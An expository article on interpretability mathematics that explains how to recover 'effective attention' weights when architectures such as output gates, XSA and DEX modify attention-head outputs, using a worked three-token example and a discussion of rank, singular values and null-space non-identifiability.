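# Recovering effective attention patterns when a model changes the attention output

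## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, uses attention to move information from one part of a text to another. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers for each. At every position, an attention head computes a weighted average of the lists from several positions. The weights form a square table, which researchers often draw as a coloured grid, called an attention map or heatmap, to see which words the model connects.

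Some architectures leave the attention weights unchanged but alter the weighted average after the head has computed it. The attention map then looks the same as it would without the alteration, even though the head's output is different. In one sense of the term, effective attention is a corrected table of weights that would produce the altered output as a weighted sum of the original value vectors. Finding such a table is mostly linear algebra, and a three-token example can show nearly everything that can go wrong with it.

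### Inside one head

For each token the head computes three vectors, multiplying the token's current representation by three matrices that the model learned in training. Two of the vectors, the query and the key, serve only for scoring: the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is a single number, the score of that pair. The third, the value, is the content that the head will mix. Stacking the vectors of all N tokens gives the matrices Q and K, with $d_k$ columns each, and V, with $d_v$ columns (its "channels"). The head then does two things:

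$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

The split into two steps follows *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them from growing so large that the softmax saturates, its gradients vanish and training stalls.

The softmax works on one row of scores at a time. It exponentiates every score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and each row sums to one. For instance, scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 exponentiate to roughly 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and dividing by their total of 5 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The scores can be any real numbers, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out; only the softmax makes the weights non-negative and normalised. The second step, $O = AV$, requires neither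 property, since matrix multiplication also works with negative weights or with rows that sum to 0.7.

Now the example that will run through all the later sections. Three tokens have value vectors with two channels each, $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (0,1)$ and $v_3 = (1,1)$, and the third token attends to them with the weights just computed. ("Attends to" is the field's verb for "puts weight on", nothing more.) Its output is

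$$0.5\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(1,1) = (0.7,\ 0.5).$$

In models that generate text from left to right, a token must not draw on tokens that come after it. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual solution, a causal mask, which adds $-\infty$ to the score of every later token before the softmax. Since the exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, those tokens get zero weight, and A is lower-triangular. In the example, the first token's row has to be (1, 0, 0), and the second token's row ends in a zero. The mask does not change the third token's row because no tokens come after it. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research on attention maps, has no causal mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

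A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and so its own A. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the standard layout, in which the layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$. This matrix mixes channels, including channels from different heads, but it acts on each token separately, so it moves nothing between positions. The product can also be written as a sum with one term per head, so it makes sense to study a head on its own.

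### The heatmap and the dispute over it

Hugging Face, a widely used library of models and code, returns A for any layer and head as a square matrix, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes. A heatmap of this matrix has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to, with darker cells for larger weights. The third row in the example has cells of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Base-size BERT has 144 heads, so a single sentence produces 144 heatmaps, which readers can page through in viewers such as BERTViz. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that heatmaps are popular because the model has already computed the weights, so viewing them takes almost no extra computation.

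Attention maps also looked informative from the start. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reported substantial linguistic knowledge in BERT's attention maps, with particular heads attending to the direct objects of verbs or the determiners of nouns. In a fairly critical discussion, Mondal and Jagtap's *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that people still use the maps to debug models.

Even in an ordinary transformer, an attention map leaves out V, so a dark cell can belong to a value vector so short that it adds almost nothing to the output. The word labels along the edges are also a simplification. Brunner and colleagues point out that heads attend to embeddings, which above the first layer already mix several words, while the usual map treats every position as if it still held its original word.

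Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain what a model does. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with an attention layer added on top. One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, clearly negative, with much of its attention on "waste". When they substituted quite different weights, concentrated on "was", the score stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this procedure separates the weights from the network that learned them and fits new ones to each text individually. When they trained whole models to attend differently, the alternative weights were less extreme. Used to guide a simpler classifier of film reviews, these weights did worse than uniform ones, though on one medical dataset they did as well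 as the originals. They concluded that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, distinguish faithful explanations, which match the model's inner workings, from plausible ones, which convince the reader. The debate often confuses the two. Newer evidence from language models is mostly discouraging. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention on function words and punctuation by 16–24% and found roughly no net improvement in behaviour, although they verified the increase only at short distances and measured behaviour at longer ones. A review of 191 studies by Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models*, still finds conflicting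 views. Kadem and Zheng's position seems reasonable for now. They treat the maps as a good source of hypotheses that need causal tests, such as removing a head and measuring what changes.

### When the output changes and the map does not

That dispute assumes that the head outputs the mixture $O = AV$. Suppose the architecture instead outputs $O' = g(O)$, where g may be a gate, a projection or something more elaborate. A depends only on Q and K, which g does not change. For a given input and given learned matrices, the heatmap therefore stays the same whatever g does, even if g multiplies everything by zero and switches the head off.

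Two recent designs modify the head output AV before it is multiplied by $W_O$. DEX, from *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025), subtracts a learned linear function of the head output from that output. XSA, from *Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026), removes the part of each output that lies along the token's own value vector. Kong and colleagues warn that standard attention visualisation "can be misleading" for a model modified with DEX.

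The maps of such a model may still differ from those of the original model, because later layers receive different inputs and so compute different weights. Training can also change the learned matrices; Kong and colleagues update the key matrix together with their new component. These effects are indirect, so a reader who compared the maps before and after would see some cells change but could not tell from them what g does to the output of its own head.

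In the example, if the architecture deletes the second channel, the third token's output changes from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.7, 0), but its row in the heatmap remains 0.5, 0.3, 0.2. That row still gives 30% of the weight to the second token, even though $v_2 = (0,1)$ lies entirely in the deleted channel and contributes nothing to the output.

Which attention weights would have produced (0.7, 0)? Writing $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for the unknown weights, the two channels give two equations:

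$$x_1 + x_3 = 0.7, \qquad x_2 + x_3 = 0.$$

One obvious solution is a weight of 0.7 on the first token and zero on the others. Other solutions exist because there are three unknowns and only two equations. The obvious solution's weights sum to 0.7 rather than 1, so a softmax could not have produced them.

Kong and colleagues put the same question for all tokens at once. They define the effective attention of a modified head as a matrix X for which

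$$XV \approx O'.$$

The definition uses ≈ because an exact solution does not always exist. V is the *original* value matrix. This restriction matters because, if the values could change, the old weights could also produce the modified output. For example, applying them to (1,0), (0,0) and (1,0), the value vectors without their second channel, gives (0.7, 0). The modified head can therefore be correctly described in at least two ways, as old weights on new values or as new weights on old values. Effective attention is the second description. An analyst calculates X from V and O' afterwards, since the model never computes it.

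The phrase has an older meaning. For Brunner and colleagues, who coined it in 2019, effective attention is the part of A that reaches the output of an ordinary, unmodified head, after they strip off whatever part of the weights multiplies to zero. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, use it in that sense and recommend plotting it in place of A. The name here for that older quantity will be *null-space-free attention*. The two answer different questions, since the older one reproduces O and the newer one aims at O'. (A third near-namesake, the "efficient attention" of Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, again concerns ordinary heads and plays no part in what follows.)

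| Symbol | Meaning | Size | Third token's row in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | attention weights from the softmax | N × N | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| V | value vectors, one per row | N × $d_v$ | (1, 1) |
| O | head output, AV | N × $d_v$ | (0.7, 0.5) |
| O' | modified output | N × $d_v$ | (0.7, 0) |
| X | effective attention, XV ≈ O' | N × N | unknown |

### Rank and singular values

Solving XV ≈ O' for X means undoing a multiplication by V. How well this works depends on which directions the value vectors point in and how large their components are along those directions.

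The rank of V is the number of independent directions among its rows. In the example, $v_3 = v_1 + v_2$, so the third vector adds no new direction and the rank is 2. The rank cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns. A head in base-size BERT has 64 channels, so the 500 value vectors for a 500-token text have at most 64 independent directions.

Singular values measure how far the value vectors extend along certain directions in channel space. For any direction, we can square each value vector's component along it and add up the squares. The singular value decomposition finds the direction with the largest sum, then the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The singular values are the square roots of these sums.

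In the example, the strongest direction is the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The squared components of the three value vectors along it are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, which add up to 3. Along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1. The squared singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and the singular values are about 1.73 and 1. As a check, the squared singular values add up to 4, which is also the sum of the squared entries of V. The number of singular values above zero equals the rank.

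The singular values determine how much the weights must change to change the output. Moving the output by one unit along a direction with singular value σ requires a weight change of length at least 1/σ. In the example, this minimum is about 0.58 along the strong diagonal and 1 along the weak one. If a singular value were 0.01, the minimum would be 100, and a barely noticeable edit to the output could produce very large recovered weights. If a singular value is zero, no choice of weights moves the output along that direction. The example has two channels and two nonzero singular values, so every possible output, including (0.7, 0), has some set of weights that produces it.

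## Which output changes can be rewritten as attention weights

Each row of the equation XV = O' is a separate problem. Exact weights for token i exist only if its modified output lies in the span of the value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. This is always true in the three-token example, but it may not be in a real head. If a head has 128 channels, a common width, the value vectors from a 50-token prompt span at most 50 dimensions, so most possible changes to the output would leave the span.

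If the architecture multiplies an attention output by a single number, or adds or subtracts multiples of value vectors, the output always stays in the span of the value vectors. A short formula then converts the old weights into the new ones for any value vectors. If the architecture treats channels differently, no such formula exists, so an analyst has to solve the equations separately for each text and may find only an approximate answer.

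### One gate value for the whole head

A gate is a multiplier that the model computes from its current input, usually with the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the simplest output gate, each token gets one multiplier $g_i$ per head. Writing $y_i$ for the head's output at token i (row i of O), the multiplier can move inside the sum:

$$y'_i = g_i \sum_j a_{ij} v_j = \sum_j (g_i a_{ij})\, v_j .$$

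The effective weights are exactly $g_i a_{ij}$. For all tokens, $X = \operatorname{diag}(g)A$, where $\operatorname{diag}(g)$ has the gate values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the third token's gate is 0.5, its output falls from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.35, 0.25) and its row of $X$ is (0.25, 0.15, 0.1).

The old row summed to 1, so the new row sums to the gate value, 0.5. Not much else changes. Cells that the causal mask set to zero stay at zero, no weight turns negative, and the first token still gets five thirds of the second token's weight. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes this as a limitation because an output gate controls how much information passes on but gives less explicit control over individual pairs of tokens.

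A head can get the same weights from inside the softmax. Some models add a learned constant $e^b$ to the softmax denominator, as if there were one more token with score b but no value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this "sink" is equivalent to a gate. If Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores, then

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^b} = a_{ij}\,\sigma(\log Z - b).$$

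In the example Z is 5. If $e^b$ is also 5, the denominator doubles and the weights are again 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The two heads have the same output, yet only one of them needs a corrected map. The sink has already shrunk the weights that come out of the softmax, whereas an output gate acts after the point where software usually reads the map. (The gates are not interchangeable in a trained model, since the sink's gate depends only on the scores and b, while an output gate has its own learned matrix.)

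A gate can also act on the value vectors before the head mixes them. If token j's value is multiplied by $h_j$, the effective weights over the ungated values are $a_{ij}h_j$, so the gate scales the columns of the attention map, whereas an output gate scales the rows. With multipliers 1, 0.5 and 0, the example row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.15, 0). These effective weights are also exact, but the proportions within the row change.

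### XSA changes one cell per row

Zhai designed XSA after measuring a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The output of its heads tended to point in the same direction as the token's own value vector, more strongly in later layers. Zhai considers this a waste of the head's capacity. The residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, already carries the token's own information to the feed-forward block that processes each token separately. XSA therefore subtracts the projection of the output onto the token's own value vector:

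$$z_i = y_i - c_i v_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{y_i\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

The subtracted vector is a multiple of $v_i$, and $v_i$ is already in the weighted sum, with weight $a_{ii}$. Collecting the two terms gives

$$z_i = \sum_{j\neq i} a_{ij}v_j + (a_{ii} - c_i)\,v_i .$$

Only the diagonal cell changes, from $a_{ii}$ to $a_{ii} - (y_i\cdot v_i)/\lVert v_i\rVert^2$. For the third token, $y_3\cdot v_3 = 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2$ and $\lVert v_3\rVert^2 = 2$, so the subtracted coefficient is $c_3 = 0.6$. The row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.3, −0.4). The new row gives 0.5 (1,0) + 0.3 (0,1) − 0.4 (1,1) = (0.1, −0.1), which matches the changed output (0.7, 0.5) − 0.6 (1,1) and is at right angles to $v_3$. The heatmap still shows 0.2 in that cell, which has the wrong size and sign.

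Writing out $y_i$ in the formula for $c_i$ shows where the negative number comes from. The term $a_{ii}$ cancels, leaving

$$x_{ii} = -\sum_{j\neq i} a_{ij}\,\frac{v_j\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

The new diagonal weight cancels whatever the other tokens contribute along $v_i$. It is negative when their value vectors mostly point in the same direction as $v_i$. Zhai found that value vectors within a sequence tend to be positively correlated, so most diagonal weights in XSA models are probably negative. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value vector, which XSA reduces to zero.

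The cancellation also means that softmax weight on the token itself affects the output only by leaving less weight for the other tokens. A head with nothing useful to collect can put most of its weight on the token itself and output almost nothing, which is why Zhai calls XSA an implicit attention sink. The projection also removes part of the other tokens' contributions, so XSA is not equivalent to a gate of size $1 - a_{ii}$, as *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) points out. Such a gate would turn (0.7, 0.5) into (0.56, 0.4), while XSA gives (0.1, −0.1).

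He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, use the same identity to compare three edits to models trained without XSA. The first removes the whole component along the token's own value, as XSA does. The second removes only what the other tokens contribute along that direction and keeps the token's own message, which gives a diagonal of −0.2 in the example. The third sets the diagonal weight to zero and rescales the rest of the row, giving (0.625, 0.375, 0). For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the average score on seven benchmarks was 61.6 without any edit, 53.4 after full removal, 60.1 after keeping the token's own message, and 39.2 after zeroing the diagonal. The size of the diagonal weight therefore matters a good deal to a trained model. Zeroing it did the most damage, even though the resulting map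 looks like ordinary attention, with no negative weights and rows that sum to one.

Removal improves performance when models are trained with it. In models that He and colleagues trained from scratch, full removal raised average benchmark scores by 0.7 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.5 points at 2.7 billion. Zhai found similar gains of 0.26, 1.03 and 1.36 points at 0.7, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Models can evidently learn to work with negative diagonal weights, but they perform worse when these weights are suddenly introduced after training.

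Whether an output change can be rewritten exactly as attention weights depends on which direction the architecture removes. He and colleagues also tried removing the part of the attention update that lies along the token's incoming hidden state. That direction is generally not a multiple of any value vector after the output projection, so a single diagonal weight can match only the size of the change along the hidden state. Belief-Attention, a close relative of XSA, keeps the exact form even though part of it works across heads. *Improved Belief-Attention in Vision Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes how it joins the outputs of all heads into one long vector, does the same with the token's values, and projects the first vector onto the second. When the result is split back into heads, each head subtracts the same coefficient $\alpha_i$ from its own diagonal weight.

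Zhang also gives a reason to think the removed part carries useful information. In an image-classification experiment, a model that used only the projected part of the attention output still learned to classify reasonably well, though less well than one that used the perpendicular part. The projected part always points along the token's own value, so only its length, the coefficient that XSA subtracts, can carry information about other tokens.

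*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a released one-billion-parameter model for mathematics that combines XSA with a gate. Each head learns what fraction of the own-value component to remove, $\tanh\gamma$, and then multiplies the result by a gate $\beta_i$ between 0 and 2. The effective weights are therefore $\beta_i a_{ij}$ for other tokens and $\beta_i(a_{ii} - c_i\tanh\gamma)$ on the diagonal. With a fraction of 0.5 and a gate of 1.5, the example row becomes (0.75, 0.45, −0.15), whose sum of 1.05 is close to the usual 1 only by coincidence. In every third layer, the model also adds a learned vector for the current word to each value. V must then refer to the values after that addition, since those are what the softmax weights mix.

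### A separate gate for every channel

Many gated models have a finer gate, with one multiplier $g_{ic}$ for each channel c. The output in that channel is

$$y'_{ic} = g_{ic}\sum_j a_{ij}v_{jc} = \sum_j (g_{ic}a_{ij})\,v_{jc},$$

which looks like the earlier formula, except that the new weights now depend on the channel. A head with 128 channels has 128 exact maps. They differ only in how strongly each row counts, but no single map replaces them all.

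Deleting the second channel, as in the previous section, is a gate with values 1 and 0. The third token's pattern is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the first channel and (0, 0, 0) in the second. The single row (0.7, 0, 0) reproduces the output in both channels for these particular value vectors, but calculating it requires the value vectors as well as the gate and softmax weights. For other value vectors, there may be no such row. Suppose a text has only one token, with value (1, 1). Its output is (1, 1), which the gate changes to (1, 0), but no multiple of (1, 1) equals (1, 0). The same problem occurs for early tokens in any causal model, because their outputs combine only a few value vectors.

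Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of gated attention. They tested mainly on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. They tried gates on the queries, the keys, the values, the head output and the output of the whole layer. A sigmoid gate on the head output worked best. It added 201 million parameters with one gate value per channel, but only 1.6 million with one per head. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

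| Gate in Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model | Average gate value | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Head output, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Head output, one value per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Head output, per channel, same for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Value vectors, one value per channel | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
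| Head output, per channel, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Head output, per channel, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The third column measures the attention sink, the tendency of heads to put much of their weight on the first token regardless of its content. Softmax rows must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. A gate near zero lets the head output little without a sink. Consistent with this explanation, the table shows the sink nearly vanishing only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the query token, and the gate can get close to zero.

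These percentages describe the softmax weights, not the effective ones. Since a gate doesn't change its own head's softmax weights, the fall from 46.7% to 7.3% must come from the model learning different queries and keys during training. In the version with one gate per head, the average gate of 0.172 would further reduce the first token's effective weight to roughly 0.013, if gate size and first-token weight are unrelated. Its share of the row would still be 7.3%, because the gate shrinks all the other weights by the same factor.

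Gating's effect on the sink has replicated better than its effect on performance. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* that unusually small initial weights make the sink worse, and that gating then sharply reduces it. In their 1.5-billion-parameter models, the gate lowered the loss by about 0.047 with small initial weights but only by about 0.004 with standard ones.

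*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, November 2026) gives a more mathematical account of why the gate works. If many tokens attend strongly to the first token (the sink), their outputs all contain a copy of its value vector. The outputs then vary together along one dominant direction, which appears as an outlier among the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. A gate on the channels multiplies each token's output by a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues prove that this can only weaken the sink's contribution, by an amount that depends on which tokens and channels the gate suppresses. In a gated Qwen model with one billion parameters, the outliers shrank after the gate.

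One way to represent a per-channel gate in a single attention map is to average the gate over the channels and use the average as one multiplier per token. Kim and colleagues tested this averaged gate as a control, measuring how much covariance remained along different directions after standardising each channel. The real gate kept 74% of the covariance along directions closely aligned with the sink and about 95% along weakly aligned ones, while the averaged gate kept 96% and 99%. An averaged map would therefore get the general shrinkage about right but lose most of the selective effect, which is the stronger reduction along sink-aligned directions.

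Kim and colleagues also use effective weights to analyze training, in which an error signal flows back from each output to the value vectors that went into it. With one gate per head, the signal from token i to $v_j$ is scaled by $g_i a_{ij}$, the same product that scales the value in the forward pass. For gates on each channel, they bound the signal by replacing $g_i$ with the token's largest gate value. They then trained a 410-million-parameter model with and without gates. The first token's value vector received 25 times the average error signal of the other tokens in the version without gates, and 5.7 times in the version with them.

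Kim and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as a production-scale model that uses the output gate Qiu's team proposed. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a sigmoid gate on every channel, applied after a signed form of attention that subtracts one attention map from another. Limite 1B has one gate value per head and token, and it is the only one of the three whose design guarantees an exact single attention map for each head.

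### DEX and the signed attention it imitates

The idea of subtracting attention maps comes from Differential Transformer. Each of its heads computes two softmax patterns from separate queries and keys, and takes the difference:

$$\left(\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) - \lambda\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\right)V,$$

where λ is a learned number. If the second pattern in the example were (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and λ were 0.5, the weights would be (0.4, 0.2, −0.1). Nobody needs to recover an effective pattern here, since the model computes the signed weights itself and multiplies them by V.

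The subtraction was originally meant to cancel noise by removing weight that both patterns put on irrelevant tokens. Kong and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation. The trained weights were not public, so they trained a 0.4-billion-parameter version and found that its attention was often less sparse than ordinary attention, with fewer weights close to zero. A substantial fraction of the tokens got negative weights instead. For example, in a sentence where the model had to name the person who receives something, the giver's name got a negative weight. The heads also duplicated one another less than in a standard transformer.

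Bringing these benefits to an existing model is awkward. Splitting each head into two would destroy much of what the model has learned, and duplicating the heads would cost memory and computing time. Kong and colleagues noticed, however, that the *absolute* sizes of the differential weights correlate well with ordinary softmax weights. They concluded that a pretrained model already has roughly the right magnitudes and mainly lacks a way to subtract. DEX therefore keeps the softmax and modifies the head output:

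$$O' = O - \lambda f_D(O), \qquad f_D(O) = OW_D,$$

where $W_D$ is a learned square matrix with one row and one column per channel. A gate rescales each channel separately, but $W_D$ can also move content from one channel to another. Suppose $\lambda W_D$ subtracts half of the first channel from the second. The example output (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0.7, 0.15). Keeping the third token's weight at 0.2, the row (0.5, −0.05, 0.2) reproduces it exactly, with a small negative weight of the kind DEX was meant to imitate. So does (0.7, 0.15, 0), which has no negative weight at all.

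As with channel gates, no formula gives the effective row from A and $W_D$ alone, except when $W_D$ multiplies all channels by the same number w. DEX is then a gate of size 1 − λw. Otherwise, an analyst has to solve for X, which Kong and colleagues do mainly with a pseudoinverse.

DEX changes only some of the heads, to preserve what the model already does well. Kong and colleagues tried choosing heads with low importance scores and heads with high entropy, which spread their attention widely. By default, they modified half the heads in each layer. Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, averaged 60.2 on 11 language benchmarks before any change. DEX raised the average to 61.9 when applied to all heads, 63.9 when applied to the least important heads, and 64.2 when applied to the heads with the highest entropy. About nine tenths of the gain from choosing high-entropy heads comes from two tests,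 a pronoun-resolution test and an inference test called MNLI. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, gained even more on MNLI, so the pronoun test is better evidence that DEX has a benefit beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning.

The second safeguard is a schedule for λ. If λ simply starts at zero, training barely moves it, because a strong pretrained model has little reason to adopt the new component. If it starts large, the sudden change makes early training unstable. For the first T steps Kong and colleagues therefore use

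$$\lambda(t) = \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{t}{T}\,\lambda_{\text{init}} + \frac{t}{T}\,\lambda_{\text{learn}},$$

with a fixed $\lambda_{\text{init}}$ and a learned $\lambda_{\text{learn}}$ that starts near zero. The first term starts at zero, peaks at a quarter of $\lambda_{\text{init}}$ halfway through, and returns to zero at step T, leaving the learned value in sole control. In effect the schedule forces the model to try out the new component for a while. With neither the schedule nor a learnable λ, the benchmark average fell from 64.2 to 62.4.

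Training updates $W_D$, $\lambda_{\text{learn}}$ and the matrices that produce keys, values and the layer's output. The query matrices and the feed-forward blocks stay frozen. The whole procedure uses 887 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the original training data.

### The same output from unchanged attention

Because $f_D$ is linear, the brackets can move. Absorbing λ into $W_D$, as Kong and colleagues do when they define effective attention,

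$$O' = (AV)(I - W_D) = A\,\bigl(V(I-W_D)\bigr).$$

A modified head can also be described as applying the old weights to new values. In the DEX example, the new values are (1, −0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5), and the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 combine them into the correct output, (0.7, 0.15). Under this description, the original heatmap is still correct.

The change can even disappear from the architecture. *Contribution Weights* (2026) writes the output of an attention layer as a sum of value vectors that have already gone through the head's part of the output projection, $W_O^h$. Since $W_O^h$ comes directly after DEX, an engineer could replace it with

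$$\widetilde W_O^h = (I-W_D)\,W_O^h$$

and delete DEX after training. The result would be a standard transformer that gives the same answers to every input. Folding the matrix into $W_O$ works even in models where several heads share one set of values, because $W_O$ has a separate block of rows for each head. It seems odd that a head's effective attention should depend on whether someone has carried out this bookkeeping step, but it does: before the merger the analyst solves for X, and after it there is no modified output left to explain.

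It also follows that DEX cannot give a model any ability that retraining $W_O$ could not. Differential Transformer differs because its second softmax changes how the head mixes tokens. DEX's gains over full fine-tuning must then come from how training proceeds. This is plausible because Qiu and colleagues lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.917 with a gate that has the same values for every input, which $W_O$ could also absorb. They suggest that this gate adds non-linearity, but multiplying by a constant is linear, and they note that two consecutive linear maps, such as those for values and output, merge into one. Better optimisation is therefore the likelier explanation.

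A recovered pattern can also attribute output to the wrong token. When the architecture deletes the second channel, the exact row (0.7, 0, 0) puts all the weight on the first token. But applying the original weights to the changed values shows that the first token contributed 0.5 to the remaining output and the third contributed 0.2. The third token's value, (1, 1), lost its second channel and became identical to the first token's. Because V is held fixed, the solution has to express this altered value in terms of the original values, and the first token's value matches it.

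Holding V fixed helps an analyst who adds DEX to a pretrained model see what it changed, because the model's own value vectors provide a common scale for before and after. The recovered pattern X shows how the head would have to reweight its existing values to produce its new output. It would be equally correct to leave the attention weights unchanged and put the change in another matrix, but then the attention map would show no difference. Holding V fixed therefore seems justified as long as the recovered pattern is presented as a comparison, and not as what the head "really" attends to. DEX complicates even the comparison, though, because its training also updates the value matrices, so the V that an analyst holds fixed belongs to the adapted model and differs somewhat from the pretrained one.

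The objection is weaker for gates and XSA. Their changes depend on the query token, so neither a single set of new value vectors nor a fixed $W_O$ can reproduce them. Keeping the original softmax weights would require a different set of value vectors for every row of the attention map. New weights are therefore the simpler description, at least where they are exact.

### Attention maps for models without attention

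The same algebra gives attention maps to models that have no softmax attention at all. Mamba, a state-space model, and gated recurrent models such as Griffin and RWKV read a text in order and carry forward a running state. In a simplified version with one number as its state, each step multiplies the old state by a decay $d_t$, adds the new input times $b_t$, and reads out the result times $c_t$. Unrolling these steps shows how much input j contributes to output i:

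$$\alpha_{ij} = c_i\,(d_{j+1}\cdots d_i)\,b_j .$$

If every decay is 0.5 and the other factors are 1, the third token's row is (0.25, 0.5, 1). An output gate of 0.4 scales the row to (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), as it would in a transformer.

Ali and colleagues derived such implicit attention matrices for the recurrent core of Mamba in 2024. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) extended them to the rest of the token-mixing block, including its output gate and a short convolution that blends neighbouring tokens. They also included Mamba's non-linear activation, which multiplies each number x by σ(x), by treating σ(x) as another weight that depends on the input. In their tests on images and text, the fuller matrices gave better explanations than those of the core alone. The fuller matrices share the drawback of channel gates,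 since each channel gets its own matrix.

Wolf and colleagues include in the map every operation that mixes tokens, together with the gates and activations. They leave out the linear layers before and after because these do not mix tokens. $W_D$ in DEX does not mix tokens either, so by their convention the map of a DEX head would be A, the same heatmap that Kong and colleagues call potentially misleading.

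## Why many attention patterns give the same output

In the DEX example, the rows (0.5, −0.05, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.15, 0) both gave the right output. They differ by (0.2, 0.2, −0.2), and these weights cancel out:

$$0.2\,(1,0) + 0.2\,(0,1) - 0.2\,(1,1) = (0,0).$$

Adding them, or any multiple of them, to any row in the example leaves the output unchanged.

When the architecture deletes the second channel, every attention row of the form (0.7 + t, t, −t) gives the required output (0.7, 0). With t = 0, the head seems not to use the second token. With t = −0.2, the row is (0.5, −0.2, 0.2), and the head seems to subtract that token. We can't use the output to choose between these readings because it is the same for both, which makes effective attention hard to recover.

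### Counting the free directions

The left null space of V is the set of rows of weights x for which xV = 0. In the example, it contains only the multiples of (1, 1, −1).

Its size follows from the rank. Multiplication by V turns N weights into an output, and the possible outputs fill only rank(V) dimensions. The rank-nullity theorem says that the remaining dimensions of the weights collapse to zero. Since the rank cannot exceed the number of channels,

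$$\dim(\text{left null space}) = N - \operatorname{rank}(V) \;\ge\; N - d_v .$$

For a head with 128 channels and a context of 32,000 tokens, the last token's attention weights can change along at least 31,872 of 32,000 directions, or 99.6%, without changing the head's output. In a causal model, token i has only i attention weights, so at least i − 128 directions are free for later tokens, and the first 128 tokens may have none. The 99.6% is a share of directions, so it does not mean that 99.6% of the attention weight has no effect on the output.

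The bound is close to exact in practice. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews and measured the rank of one head's value vectors after the output projection. The rank rose with the number of tokens until it reached 64, the number of channels, and then stayed there. Computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers counted only those above a threshold tied to rounding error. With a higher threshold, more directions would count as free, because changing the attention weights along a direction with a tiny singular value barely changes the output. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of the input features that a model's weight matrices ignore, uses an energy threshold because the exact null space is brittle for learned matrices.

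### Softmax weights are not unique either

Brunner and colleagues call a head's attention weights *identifiable* for a given input if the head's output determines them uniquely. By the count above, the weights are not identifiable whenever the text has more than $d_v$ tokens. Applying the output projection first does not change this, because multiplying by another matrix cannot raise the rank.

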